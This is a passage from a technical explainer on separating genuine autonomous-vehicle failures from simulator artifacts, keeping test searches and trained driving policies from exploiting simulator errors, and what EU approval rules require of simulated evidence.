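The tester can then look for impossible motion. At 20 steps per second, a pedestrian who moves 60 cm between two steps is running at 12 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A car that takes a curve with a radius of 15 m at 15 m/s has a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 15 m/s², while tires with a friction coefficient of 1.0 can supply only 9.8 m/s². The tester can also check whether the car's motion matches its commands. One of the crashes found by *DriveFuzz* was traced to CARLA this way.

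An impossible value is evidence that a crash is an artifact only if the value helped cause the crash. If a car flies into the air after a collision, the simulation of the impact is wrong, but the collision itself may be genuine.

A tester can check for contact with an independent oracle, which uses the recorded positions and exact outlines of the car and the pedestrian instead of the simulator's collision signal. That signal can miss contacts, as Fu and colleagues found in CARLA, and it can also report false ones. For example, a car 1.8 m wide might pass a pedestrian 0.5 m wide with their centers 1.25 m apart sideways. The true gap is 10 cm, but if both collision shapes extend 10 cm too far on each side, the simulator reports a hit. The collision is an artifact, but passing a pedestrian that closely is still a problem, so the tester should relabel the run as a near miss instead of deleting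 it.

This oracle is independent only of the collision code. If faulty physics put the car in the wrong place, the calculated gap is wrong too.

### Changing one thing at a time

Rerunning a scenario with a single change can show what a crash depends on. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at 4.0 m/s when the physics engine uses steps of 0.05 seconds. If steps of 0.025 and 0.0125 seconds both give 4.1 m/s, the step length is not the cause. If they give 2.2 m/s and then no contact, the crash is probably a numerical artifact. The driving software has to update at the same rate in every run, because otherwise the shorter steps may also make the car react faster.

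When Li and colleagues compared replayed traffic with reactive traffic, they used the same scene and random seed (a number that fixes a simulator's random choices) for each pair of runs, so only the traffic differed. If a particular rear-end crash disappears once the car behind can brake, the replay probably caused it.

Software can automate such comparisons. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes an existing tool, ROCAS, that reruns a scenario with different software and physical parameters to narrow down the cause of a failure. This requires a scenario that the simulator can replay.

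By making small changes to the scenario, the tester can measure how precisely the conditions have to line up for the failure to occur. The tester might vary the pedestrian's speed and starting time in five small steps each and run all 25 combinations. Doing this around near misses can also uncover new failures. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) found 129% more failures this way than with a random approach.

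### Failures that vanish under small changes

If only one of the 25 combinations ends in a crash, the failure may still be genuine, because a driving system can have real faults that appear only under very specific conditions.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that cause crashes. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios by altering the list of vehicles each planner received. Their algorithm first hid one vehicle for the whole run. If the car crashed, the algorithm looked for the shortest time the vehicle could be hidden and still cause the crash. It then restored more detections and added small errors in position and orientation. It kept a change only if the car still crashed and a standard measure of perception quality improved.

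In a left-turn scenario, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm were enough to cause a crash. Most of the error sequences the algorithm found scored above the 99th percentile of a real detector's results on recorded drives, so the planners crashed even though their perception was better than usual by this measure.

These crashes were isolated. When the researchers randomly changed some detections and added noise, the share of runs that still crashed fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Random sampling had not revealed the problem, because before the search they had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no crash in any scenario.

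A hundred samples without a crash rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If one such left turn in 10,000 ended in a crash, 100 samples would include no crashes 99% of the time, yet a fleet that made a million of these turns would crash about 100 times. Sadeghi and colleagues could not rule out such errors on real roads. The individual error sequences were fairly likely under their model, but they could not calculate the total probability of all the sequences that cause a crash.

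If a failure disappears when the scenario changes slightly, that is evidence that it is rare, but not that it is an artifact. The tester can check which change makes the crash disappear. Pedestrians' speeds vary on real roads, so a crash that vanishes when the pedestrian walks 1% faster may simply be improbable. The physics engine's time step has no counterpart on a road, so a crash that depends on it is more likely to be an artifact. This test isn't conclusive, because any numerical change can alter the outcome when the margin between a crash and a near miss is tiny.

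Finding the mechanism behind a failure is more useful. Some of the error sequences gradually shifted a vehicle's reported position, which misled the software that tracks objects across frames. Engineers can investigate that weakness without knowing how often it would cause a crash.

### Could a competent driver have avoided the crash?

Checking whether a model driver would have avoided a crash separates faults in the driving system from crashes that no driver could have prevented, but it does not identify artifacts. If a rendering error hides a pedestrian from the car's detector, a model driver who knows the pedestrian's position would avoid the crash, but the crash is still an artifact.

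Waymo's safety team, for example, uses a simulated reference agent for comparison, with response time and braking based on data from human drivers (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates a probability instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. It calculates how likely a skilled and attentive driver is to be unable to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in, brakes ahead or drives more slowly.

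Simpler rules are easier to apply but can mislead. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, examine the last two seconds before a crash. They call it avoidable if, at any moment, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

v²/(2 × 6.5 m/s²) + 1.5 m.

At 15 m/s, this distance is 18.8 m. If another car cuts in half a second before impact, the lane may have been clear for much farther than that just before the cut-in. The rule could then classify the crash as avoidable even though the driver had no reason to brake before then. Ghazal and colleagues chose the limits themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. The rule counted about 40% of their method's crashes as avoidable in one set-up and about 80% in another, where the ego vehicle chose its speed differently.

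### How much does agreement between simulators prove?

A second simulator can expose errors that reruns in the first one repeat. How much its agreement proves depends on how often artifacts recur there. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a genuine failure after agreement = odds before × P(recurs | genuine)/P(recurs | artifact).

If a tester has 100 genuine failures and 100 artifacts, and a second simulator reproduces 80% of the genuine failures and 10% of the artifacts, then 90 of the 200 recur and 80 of those are genuine. Agreement between the simulators therefore raises the probability that a failure is genuine from 50% to 89%. If the simulators share errors, so that 40% of the artifacts recur, the probability rises only to 80/120, or 67%.

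The starting odds matter as much as the simulators. In the earlier example of a very safe car, only 7% of simulated failures were genuine. The same calculation then gives much lower probabilities:

| Genuine before the check | Artifacts that recur | Genuine if the failure recurs | Genuine if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 7% | 10% | 38% | 2% |
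| 7% | 40% | 13% | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a tester would rarely know the recurrence rates. Still, a failure that does not recur may deserve attention, because almost one in five such failures in the first row is genuine.

A third simulator adds evidence only if its errors differ from those of the second. With even starting odds and independent errors, if the failure also recurred in a third simulator with the same recurrence rates, the probability that it is genuine would rise from 89% to 98%. If the third used the same engine as the second and reproduced almost everything the second did, the probability would stay close to 89%.

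### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping systems in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call *digital siblings*. They searched for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then ran the roads from each search in the other simulator. They grouped similar roads by number of turns and maximum curvature, and multiplied each group's failure rates in the two simulators. In one group of roads with three turns, the car never failed in BeamNG but sometimes failed in Udacity, so the combined rate was zero.

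The researchers compared these rates with results from a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale model car. In the twin, the car never failed on the group of three-turn roads, which suggests that the Udacity failures were spurious. For one lane-keeping system, the correlation with the twin's failure rates was 0.65 for BeamNG, 0.58 for Udacity and 0.71 for the combination. The combination had a higher correlation than either simulator alone in four of six comparisons, and a lower one than both in one.

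Multiplying the failure rates from the two simulators is cautious, since a car that fails in half the runs in each gets a combined rate of only 25%. The digital twin is also a simulation, so these results do not show how well the method predicts failures of a full-size car on a road.

### MultiSim: searching in two simulators at once

Digital siblings compare results only after the searches have finished, so each search may spend most of its time on failures specific to one simulator. Sorokin and colleagues built MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It has four objectives:

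- Maximize the car's largest distance from the lane center in the first simulator.
- Maximize the same distance in the second simulator.
- Minimize the difference between the two distances.
- Maximize the difference between the new road and roads already in an archive.

The search varies the angles and lengths of five road segments. A run fails if the car is ever more than 2.2 m from the lane center.

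The researchers tested every pair of three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Udacity and Donkey, unlike BeamNG, use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid. Donkey also served as the digital twin in the earlier study. The three lane-keeping systems were DAVE-2, a convolutional neural network that steers from camera images; ViT, which does the same with a transformer; and TCP, which combines images with a planned path.

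To check a failure, the team ran the road five times in each simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as *valid* only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. Valid failures recurred across simulators, but the team did not confirm any failures on a real road.

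Part of MultiSim's lead over single-simulator search comes from how the share of valid failures is calculated. MultiSim's failures have already occurred in two simulators, so they have to recur in only one more to count as valid, while failures from a single-simulator search have to recur in two. Suppose a single-simulator search returns 100 failures, of which 70 recur in a second simulator and 47 of those also recur in a third, so its valid share is 47%. Discarding the 30 that did not recur in the second simulator would raise the share to 47/70 = 67% without finding any more valid failures.

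The number of valid failures therefore also matters. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair, but also many invalid ones. For TCP, searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found more valid failures than searching in either alone.

The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% of TCP's failures were valid. Shared errors could have inflated the 99%, because Udacity, which confirmed those failures, uses the same engine as Donkey. But a shared engine does not guarantee agreement, since only 55% of DAVE-2's failures were valid when BeamNG and Udacity ran the search and Donkey checked the results.

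Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads would produce disagreement between simulators, so that MultiSim could skip them. This raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44% for TCP in BeamNG and Donkey, but for DAVE-2 the share fell from 99% to 93%.

But skipping cases where the simulators disagree can discard useful evidence. The researchers noticed that the car steered less sharply in Udacity than in the other simulators, which may explain many failures that occurred only there. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a short stretch of road led into a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in Donkey. The BeamNG failure could be an artifact, or BeamNG could be reproducing something that Donkey's simpler physics leaves out.

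### The backward algorithm: adapting a failure to a better simulator

Detailed simulators are slow, so testers often search in a simple one first. Replaying the same actions in the detailed simulator may not reproduce a failure, perhaps because the car arrives slightly later and misses the pedestrian. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore let an adversarial agent adjust the actions. They find a crash in the simple simulator with adaptive stress testing, then use the *backward algorithm* to transfer it:

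1. Start the detailed simulation ten steps before the end of the recorded failure.
2. Train the agent from that point until one of its runs ends in a crash.
3. Move the starting point back four steps and train again. Repeat this until the agent can cause a crash from the beginning.
4. If training at one point reaches its limit without a crash, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the failure as spurious.

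The first runs are very short, so the algorithm can often reject a spurious failure cheaply.

In one experiment, the simple simulator used steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one used steps of 0.1 seconds, so the researchers repeated each recorded action five times. The backward algorithm found a crash after 19,760 steps in the detailed simulator, while a direct search needed 44,800. In another experiment, where the detailed simulator added lidar-based perception, the backward algorithm reduced the number of steps from 135,000 to 6,330. The backward algorithm's counts exclude the first search in the simple simulator, which took 25,600 steps in the first experiment and 100,000 in the second.

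Koren and colleagues do not report how many failures the algorithm rejected, so the accuracy of the rejection rule is unknown. A successful transfer is also only limited evidence of a genuine failure. The agent can change its actions, so the new crash may differ from the original. The transfer is itself a search that rewards crashes, so it can exploit errors in the detailed simulator. The researchers also acknowledge that the method may miss failures with no close counterpart in the simple simulator.

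### SimFusion: choosing a simulator for each scenario

SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues published in November 2026, alternates between a simple and a detailed simulator during the search. To find out when the simple one is good enough, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both. The two simulators produced the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

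Some scenarios fail only in the simple simulator, which suggests that the failure is spurious. Others fail only in the detailed simulator, which suggests that the simple one missed a failure. The second kind of disagreement was much more common.

Two simulators can have a high agreement rate even if failures in one rarely recur in the other, because most scenarios pass. Only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators. If two simulators each reported failures in 10% of scenarios, independently, they would still agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of scenarios, although a failure in one would not make a failure in the other more likely.

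The researchers used the paired results to train a classifier that predicts from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator. Otherwise it uses the detailed one. In the same amount of time, SimFusion found an average of 156 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 74 for a search in the detailed simulator alone. It also needed fewer runs in the detailed simulator (3,085 instead of 4,500). Collecting the training data for Autoware took another 7.4 hours, but later searches can reuse the data.

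Much of SimFusion's improvement seems to come from mixing the simulators, although the researchers credit the classifier. In their comparison, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose between the simulators at random.

The faster search also misses failures. The team took a sample of scenarios that SimFusion had run only in the simple simulator, where they passed, and reran them in the detailed one. In the test with a crossing pedestrian, 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding failures, but its passes are poor evidence of safety. Some of its confirmed failures may also be artifacts of CARLA or BeamNG, the detailed simulators used as the reference.

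### Reproducing a crash physically

Physical tests do not depend on a simulator's errors, but testers have time for only a few. The best candidates are severe crashes that still appear genuine after the other checks and represent many similar crashes. A few failures that only some simulators reproduce are also worth testing, because the results may show which simulator to trust for that kind of scenario.

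One passing run on a track is weak evidence that a simulated failure was an artifact. If a genuine fault makes the real car fail half the time, the car will still pass four runs in a row 6% of the time. It would pass seven in a row less than 1% of the time.

If the real car also fails, the tester has to check that the cause is the same as in the simulation, because a car can fail the same scenario in several ways, as the track tests with the hesitating pedestrian showed.

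If the real car passes repeatedly, the tester can measure the road's friction, the car's speed and the dummy's movement, and rerun the simulation with those values. If the simulated car now passes too, the original crash may have depended on conditions that the track test did not reproduce, so it remains unexplained. If it still crashes with the same software and timing, the simulator is probably at fault.

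## How can searches and training be kept from exploiting the simulator?

After a tester traces one crash to a simulator error, the next search may return a hundred more like it. Testers can prevent many of these crashes by restricting the scenarios the search can try. To keep learned policies from exploiting such errors, developers instead vary the simulator during training or penalize unusual driving.

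### Keeping a search within plausible traffic

The simplest restriction is a hard limit on how road users move. Cornelisse and colleagues used such limits in policy training, and the same limits would work in a search. A vehicle's acceleration or braking can't exceed 8 m/s². Its sideways movement can't exceed 0.84 times its forward movement, so it can't slide sideways while nearly stationary. They also capped the change in heading at 30° per 0.1-second step. When they checked this cap against 11 million recorded movements, only 0.71% exceeded it. Most of these were probably recording errors or pedestrians turning on the spot, since no car turns at 300° per second.

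A check like this shows whether a limit excludes ordinary traffic, but tests also need to include rare movements. DriveFuzz, for example, limits pedestrians to about 6 mph, or 2.7 m/s, but a child chasing a ball can run at 4 m/s. If the driving system predicts walking speed for every pedestrian, it may brake too late for the child, and no search within the limit would find this failure.

A likelihood penalty is less rigid. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as finding the most probable sequence of states and actions that ends in a failure. The probability comes from an assumed model of the surroundings, so a poor model can hide a real failure. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration at each step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1, independently of the previous step. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s who stops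 within one second slows by 1.5 m/s² for ten steps. Compared with walking steadily, this lowers the probability density by a factor of

exp(10 × 1.5²/(2 × 0.1)) = exp(112.5) ≈ 10⁴⁹.

People do stop halfway across a road, and in Fremont's track tests the real car hit a dummy that did. The model is wrong because someone who has started to slow down usually keeps slowing. Koren and colleagues' milder penalty would subtract only about 17 points for the same stop, but it also allowed scenarios in which pedestrians walked into the car.

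A traffic model trained on recordings can learn that people finish stopping once they start. In *SaFeR*, such a model gives a probability for each possible next movement, and the adversarial vehicle picks from that distribution. However, *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that most recorded traffic is uneventful, which makes it harder for these models to produce dangerous situations. The training set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 500,000 nine-second recordings, or 1,250 hours in total. If drivers go the wrong way on average once in 10,000 hours of recordings, there is an 88% chance that the set contains no example. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off in which a search that aims only for crashes produces unrealistic behavior, while strict realism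 limits make the search less effective.

These restrictions only address unrealistic road users. They don't prevent false crashes caused by an oversized collision shape. (Fault-based rewards don't solve that problem either.)

### An audit sample outside the limits

To find out what a search limit excludes, the tester can run some scenarios outside it. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 runs keep pedestrians below 2.7 m/s, and the other 500 draw speeds at random between 2.7 and 6 m/s. If 40 of the 500 end in a crash, the tester diagnoses each one. Perhaps 37 are simulator artifacts or unavoidable, and in the other three the car detected a running child in time but predicted that the child would move at walking pace. The limit would have hidden this fault, so the tester should add running children to the main search.

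The audit runs should be sampled at random, because a search guided toward crashes would soon fill them with the artifacts that the limit was meant to exclude. Even if none of the 500 runs reveals a genuine failure, the genuine failure rate in that range could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

Testers can also apply the limits to recorded crashes and near misses from real roads. Any event that falls outside the limits is direct evidence that they are too strict.

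### Randomizing the simulator's settings

*Domain randomization* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different settings. One reason to do this, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), is that policies tend to exploit a simulator's peculiarities to do things that are impossible in reality. If a policy takes a curve at a speed that requires a friction coefficient of 1.0, the car will slide off the road in versions where the coefficient is 0.7, so the policy no longer benefits from taking the curve that fast.

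*Physical AI* (2026) recommends changing each setting as often as it changes in reality. Friction might differ from one street to the next, while the car's mass stays the same for a whole drive. If friction changed at every step, its effects would mostly average out, and the policy would get little practice on slippery roads.

Randomizing the simulator's settings should work if their range includes the real vehicle's behavior, according to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025). Sometimes no range includes it, because the simulator's model is wrong. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes work on four-legged robots in which researchers first had to improve the motor model, then randomized only what they still didn't know.

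The simulated score is a poor guide to how much randomization a policy needs. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained policies to drift a vehicle around figure-eight paths. A policy trained without random disturbances to the vehicle's motion succeeded in 80% of 100 simulated trials and one trained with them in 75%, but only the policy trained with disturbances worked on the real vehicle.

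### Errors that every version shares

Training on more settings reduces simulation optimization bias, but it can't remove an error that every setting shares, such as a collision detector that always misses light contact.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a formal example in which a small shared error makes training choose an unsafe policy. The policy picks one of two actions, each of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also has a safety cost. With one choice of numbers, the probabilities of reaching that state are:

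| | Every simulated version | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 55% | 60% |
| Second action | 50% | 55% |

If the safety limit is 55%, training picks the first action, which earns more reward and seems to meet the limit. In reality, the first action exceeds the limit, and only the second is safe.

The researchers also tested a remote-controlled race car. A policy trained with randomization kept the car within its safety limit in simulation but clearly exceeded the limit in reality. Their method, SPiDR, simulates each step in several randomized versions of the simulator and adds a penalty where the predictions disagree. With this penalty, the real car stayed within the limit. SPiDR increased the training time for one camera-based policy from 30 minutes to 33.

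However, disagreement can't reveal an error that all versions share. If every version lets a car drive through a street barrier, their predictions agree and SPiDR adds no penalty. SPiDR's safety proof assumes that the real dynamics are close to the randomized ones.

Using several simulators adds variety that changing one simulator's settings can't. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot's policy in three simulators at once. The policy succeeded in 93% of attempts in one of these simulators and 100% in another, but only 56% in MuJoCo, where it had not been trained. The best policy trained in a single simulator succeeded in 50% of attempts in MuJoCo.

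High scores in every training simulator are therefore weak evidence that a policy will work elsewhere. The simulators may share an error, or the policy may learn to tell them apart and exploit each one differently. For example, a driving policy might identify the simulator from the tires' grip on the first bend, then take curves fast in one simulator and pass close to pedestrians in another. The MuJoCo result doesn't show that the policy exploited each simulator differently, since it may have performed badly only because the physics was unfamiliar.

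### Varying the traffic

Varied traffic discourages maneuvers that work only with one kind of driver. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, one network receives its reward weights as an input, so it can play aggressive, normal and cautious drivers without further training. But because these drivers all come from the same network, they may share conventions. Adding IDM cars, learned traffic and replayed recordings would make the training traffic more varied, though developers need to keep at least one kind of traffic out of training for testing.

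The same researchers also tried limiting when the learned policy is in control. Their hybrid planner uses the rule-based PDM-Closed and switches to the self-play policy only if all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidate paths score zero. The hybrid's benchmark score was 57 in IDM traffic and 74 in self-play traffic, compared with 45 and 59 for the self-play policy alone. The gap between the scores in the two kinds of traffic did not shrink.

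### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues penalized self-play policies for driving differently from people. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers and froze it. A second policy then learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, or 63 years of driving, earning 1 point for reaching its destination and losing 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. For each situation o that this policy encountered, the penalty was proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

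D = Σ τ(a|o) log(τ(a|o)/π(a|o)),

where τ(a|o) is the imitating network's probability of choosing action a, and π(a|o) is the policy's. Suppose the only choices are to yield or to go, and the network yields 90% of the time. If the policy yields 50% of the time, D is 0.37. If it yields only 1% of the time, D is 3.8.

The researchers varied the amount of human driving and tested each policy on 10,000 new scenes:

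| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | Left the road, replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. A traffic model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

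More human driving data often made no difference. At-fault collisions did not fall further between 3 and 30 hours of data. A score for how closely the driving resembled recorded traffic rose from 0.68 to 0.725 with 30 minutes and then stayed there. When the policy trained on only 100 scenes, its at-fault collision rate on 200 difficult test scenes was higher with 3 hours of data (24%) than with 30 minutes (18%). The number of training scenes mattered much more. With 30 minutes of human driving, increasing the training scenes from 10 to 50,000 lowered the at-fault rate on ordinary scenes from 14% to 0.7%.

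The improvement may be partly due to the test, because replayed cars can't react, which favors a policy that drives at a human pace and stays near the recorded path. On the difficult scenes with reactive IDM cars, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with 3 hours. The researchers did not test the policies with live human drivers.

The penalty also looks only at individual actions. A policy that steers half a degree farther left than a person at every step seems almost human at each moment but ends up in the next lane. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize a policy for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

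true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, and χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits its states and actions than the base policy does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees no improvement. The bound does not apply if the new policy reaches a situation that the base policy never does.

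In the highway-ramp simulation, a policy trained with this penalty on states and actions earned a true reward of −1,150, compared with −2,280 for the human-like base policy. Penalizing actions alone worked almost as well (−1,290). In a simulation of insulin treatment, however, only the penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which developers would find harder to choose without knowing the true reward.

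### CounterPlay: retrying failures in another style

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started with a policy that had already trained in self-play for 100 billion steps. Its most common failure was running out of time, often because it kept waiting for a gap. Their method turns such failures into training examples:

1. After a failure, use the policy's own estimates of future reward to choose an earlier moment from which to retry.
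2. Restore the simulation to that moment and retry in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react.
3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that had not done so by then in the original style.
4. Repeat the best retry with new random numbers. In the experiment, 88% passed this check.
5. Train the policy to reproduce the successful behavior in its normal style.

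The researchers gave this method and several alternatives another billion steps each. One alternative adapted the human-data penalty of Cornelisse and colleagues. The scores below are averages over eight kinds of traffic:

| Additional training | Difficult scenes | Random scenes | At-fault collisions, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 66.8 | 3.8% |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 68.2 | 2.2% |
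| Adapted human-data penalty | 58.7 | 69.9 | Not reported |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 75.9 | 2.6% |

CounterPlay fixed 46% of the timeouts on difficult scenes, compared with 5% for more self-play. But it failed on 4.9% of the cases the original policy had completed, compared with 3.7% for more self-play. The comparison doesn't show that human data is less useful in general, because the penalty came after 100 billion steps of self-play instead of shaping the policy from the beginning.

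The score rose in all eight kinds of traffic, including IDM and replayed cars, so the gain does not depend on driving among copies of the policy. But CounterPlay corrects failures, and an exploit usually appears as a success. If a retry succeeds by passing through a barrier, it will probably succeed again with new random numbers, and the policy will learn to imitate it.

### A test that developers do not tune against

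Developers can look for exploits by testing the finished policy in a *held-out simulator*, one they did not use for training or tuning. It should differ from the training simulator in the parts most likely to contain errors, such as the collision code or the traffic model. MuJoCo was the held-out simulator for the humanoid robot. Likewise, a failure that MultiSim's search finds in two simulators needs a third for independent confirmation.

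Real data can serve the same purpose. Developers can run the perception software on recordings they have never used, or repeat a few scenarios on a track. Recordings avoid rendering artifacts, but they can't show what would have happened if the car had taken a different path.

A held-out test loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all fail in 5% of scenarios, and developers test each on 1,000 scenarios. The measured failure rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the results are independent, the lowest of the 20 rates will average about 3.7%, although no version is better than the others. Repeated use can also lead developers to favor versions that exploit the held-out simulator's errors, as happened when NVIDIA's team tuned PilotNet with its simulator.

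Developers can slow this down by running the test only before major releases, recording every use and keeping individual scenarios secret from the team that trains the policy. Once they use a result to change the policy, the test becomes a development test and the next release needs a new one.

### Repairing an exploit

A held-out test may reveal that a policy exploits the simulator, but engineers still have to fix the flaw. A simple scripted policy that reproduces the exploit can help them check the fix. For the red-light exploit that Sisask and colleagues found, a script could drive the detour through the oncoming lane. If engineers then penalize entering the intersection on red in any lane, this script should incur the new penalty, and a second script that waits for green should not.

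Recorded human drives are useful scripts too, because their outcomes are known. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed such drives in their simulator, the average position error was about a millimeter and there were no collisions, but the simulator counted 0.8% of the drives as leaving the road. The map may be wrong in those places, or the drivers may have crossed the road's edge, perhaps to enter a driveway. Engineers should examine these drives before penalizing a policy for the same behavior.

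After a repair, engineers should rerun earlier passes as well as failures. The new red-light rule may turn some passes into failures, and a change to the physics can affect scenarios unrelated to the original problem. If there are too many passes to repeat, rerunning a random sample at least shows whether the fix changed many of them. The policy also needs more training, because it learned the swerve under the old rule and changing the scoring alone doesn't change its behavior.

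The script then becomes a *regression test*, which runs again whenever the simulator changes. If the original bug appears in 10% of runs, engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

### What each method addresses and costs

| Method | What it addresses | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility limits on a search | Unrealistic road users | Errors in physics, images or collision detection | Excluded genuine failures, plus runs for an audit sample |
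| Randomized settings | Dependence on one value of friction, delay or similar | Errors common to every version | More training, and sometimes overly cautious driving |
| Several training simulators | Peculiarities of one simulator | Shared errors, or separate exploits in each | Matching scenes and controls across simulators |
| Varied traffic | Dependence on one kind of driver | Errors unrelated to traffic | Building and running several traffic models |
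| Human driving data | Conventions and maneuvers unlike people's | Situations missing from the recordings | 30 minutes of recordings, and 15 hours of training on one graphics card |
| CounterPlay | Failures that more self-play does not fix | Successes that rely on an artifact | 1 billion steps, after 100 billion of self-play |
| Held-out test | Finds exploits of the training simulator | Errors that both simulators share | A separate simulator or real runs, and restricted use |
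| Repair and regression test | One known error | Exploits that nobody has found | Engineers' time, reruns and retraining |

Lei and colleagues found that running three simulators together added little computing time, with each round of training taking 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for the slowest simulator alone. Making friction, controls and rewards equivalent across the simulators is harder. When an error is known, such as a collision detector that misses light contact, fixing it is usually a better use of that effort than training around it.

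## What should a safety case disclose about simulated evidence?

Regulators judge the results of simulation from documents, and rarely watch a search run or see engineers repair a simulator. Increasingly, those documents include a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft United Nations rules, describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence.

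Suppose a company claims that its car avoids pedestrians who cross city streets at up to 4 m/s. Its evidence is the results of two searches. The first covered this range and found faults, which engineers fixed, and the second found no more. The company's argument depends on another claim, that the simulator would have reported any collision. If the collision detector misses light contact, the company can report its results truthfully and still be wrong about the car.

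### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible and to collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026 to add rules for automated parking, but left Part 4 unchanged.

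| Subject | What Part 4 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | The simulator's assumptions, the limits that follow from them, and the range of scenarios used to validate it | Whether to list simulator errors that a later search reveals |
| Physical validation | A comparison with real measurements, such as detection rates, speeds or the moment when braking starts | How large a difference is acceptable, which the manufacturer has to justify |
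| Uncertainty | Estimates of the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and of its effect on the results | The size of the safety margins that the manufacturer may have to add |
| Independence | The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of the complete simulation system | Whether the people who validate the simulator must be separate from those who develop the car |

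Some of the requirements address errors that can produce false crashes. Manufacturers must estimate numerical errors, including those caused by the length of the time step. They must also be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the simulator uses random numbers. That would be hard with the flaky CARLA set-ups that Amini and colleagues tested.

Simulation alone isn't enough for approval. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they are relevant to the vehicle's intended use. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). That test would not confirm the company's claim about pedestrians moving at 4 m/s, but the authority can ask for additional scenarios.

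After approval, manufacturers must report every year on how the system performs on the road, including evidence that its safety is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports could reveal that a simulator overstated the car's safety, but only once the car is in traffic.

### Does the law cover failures found by a search?

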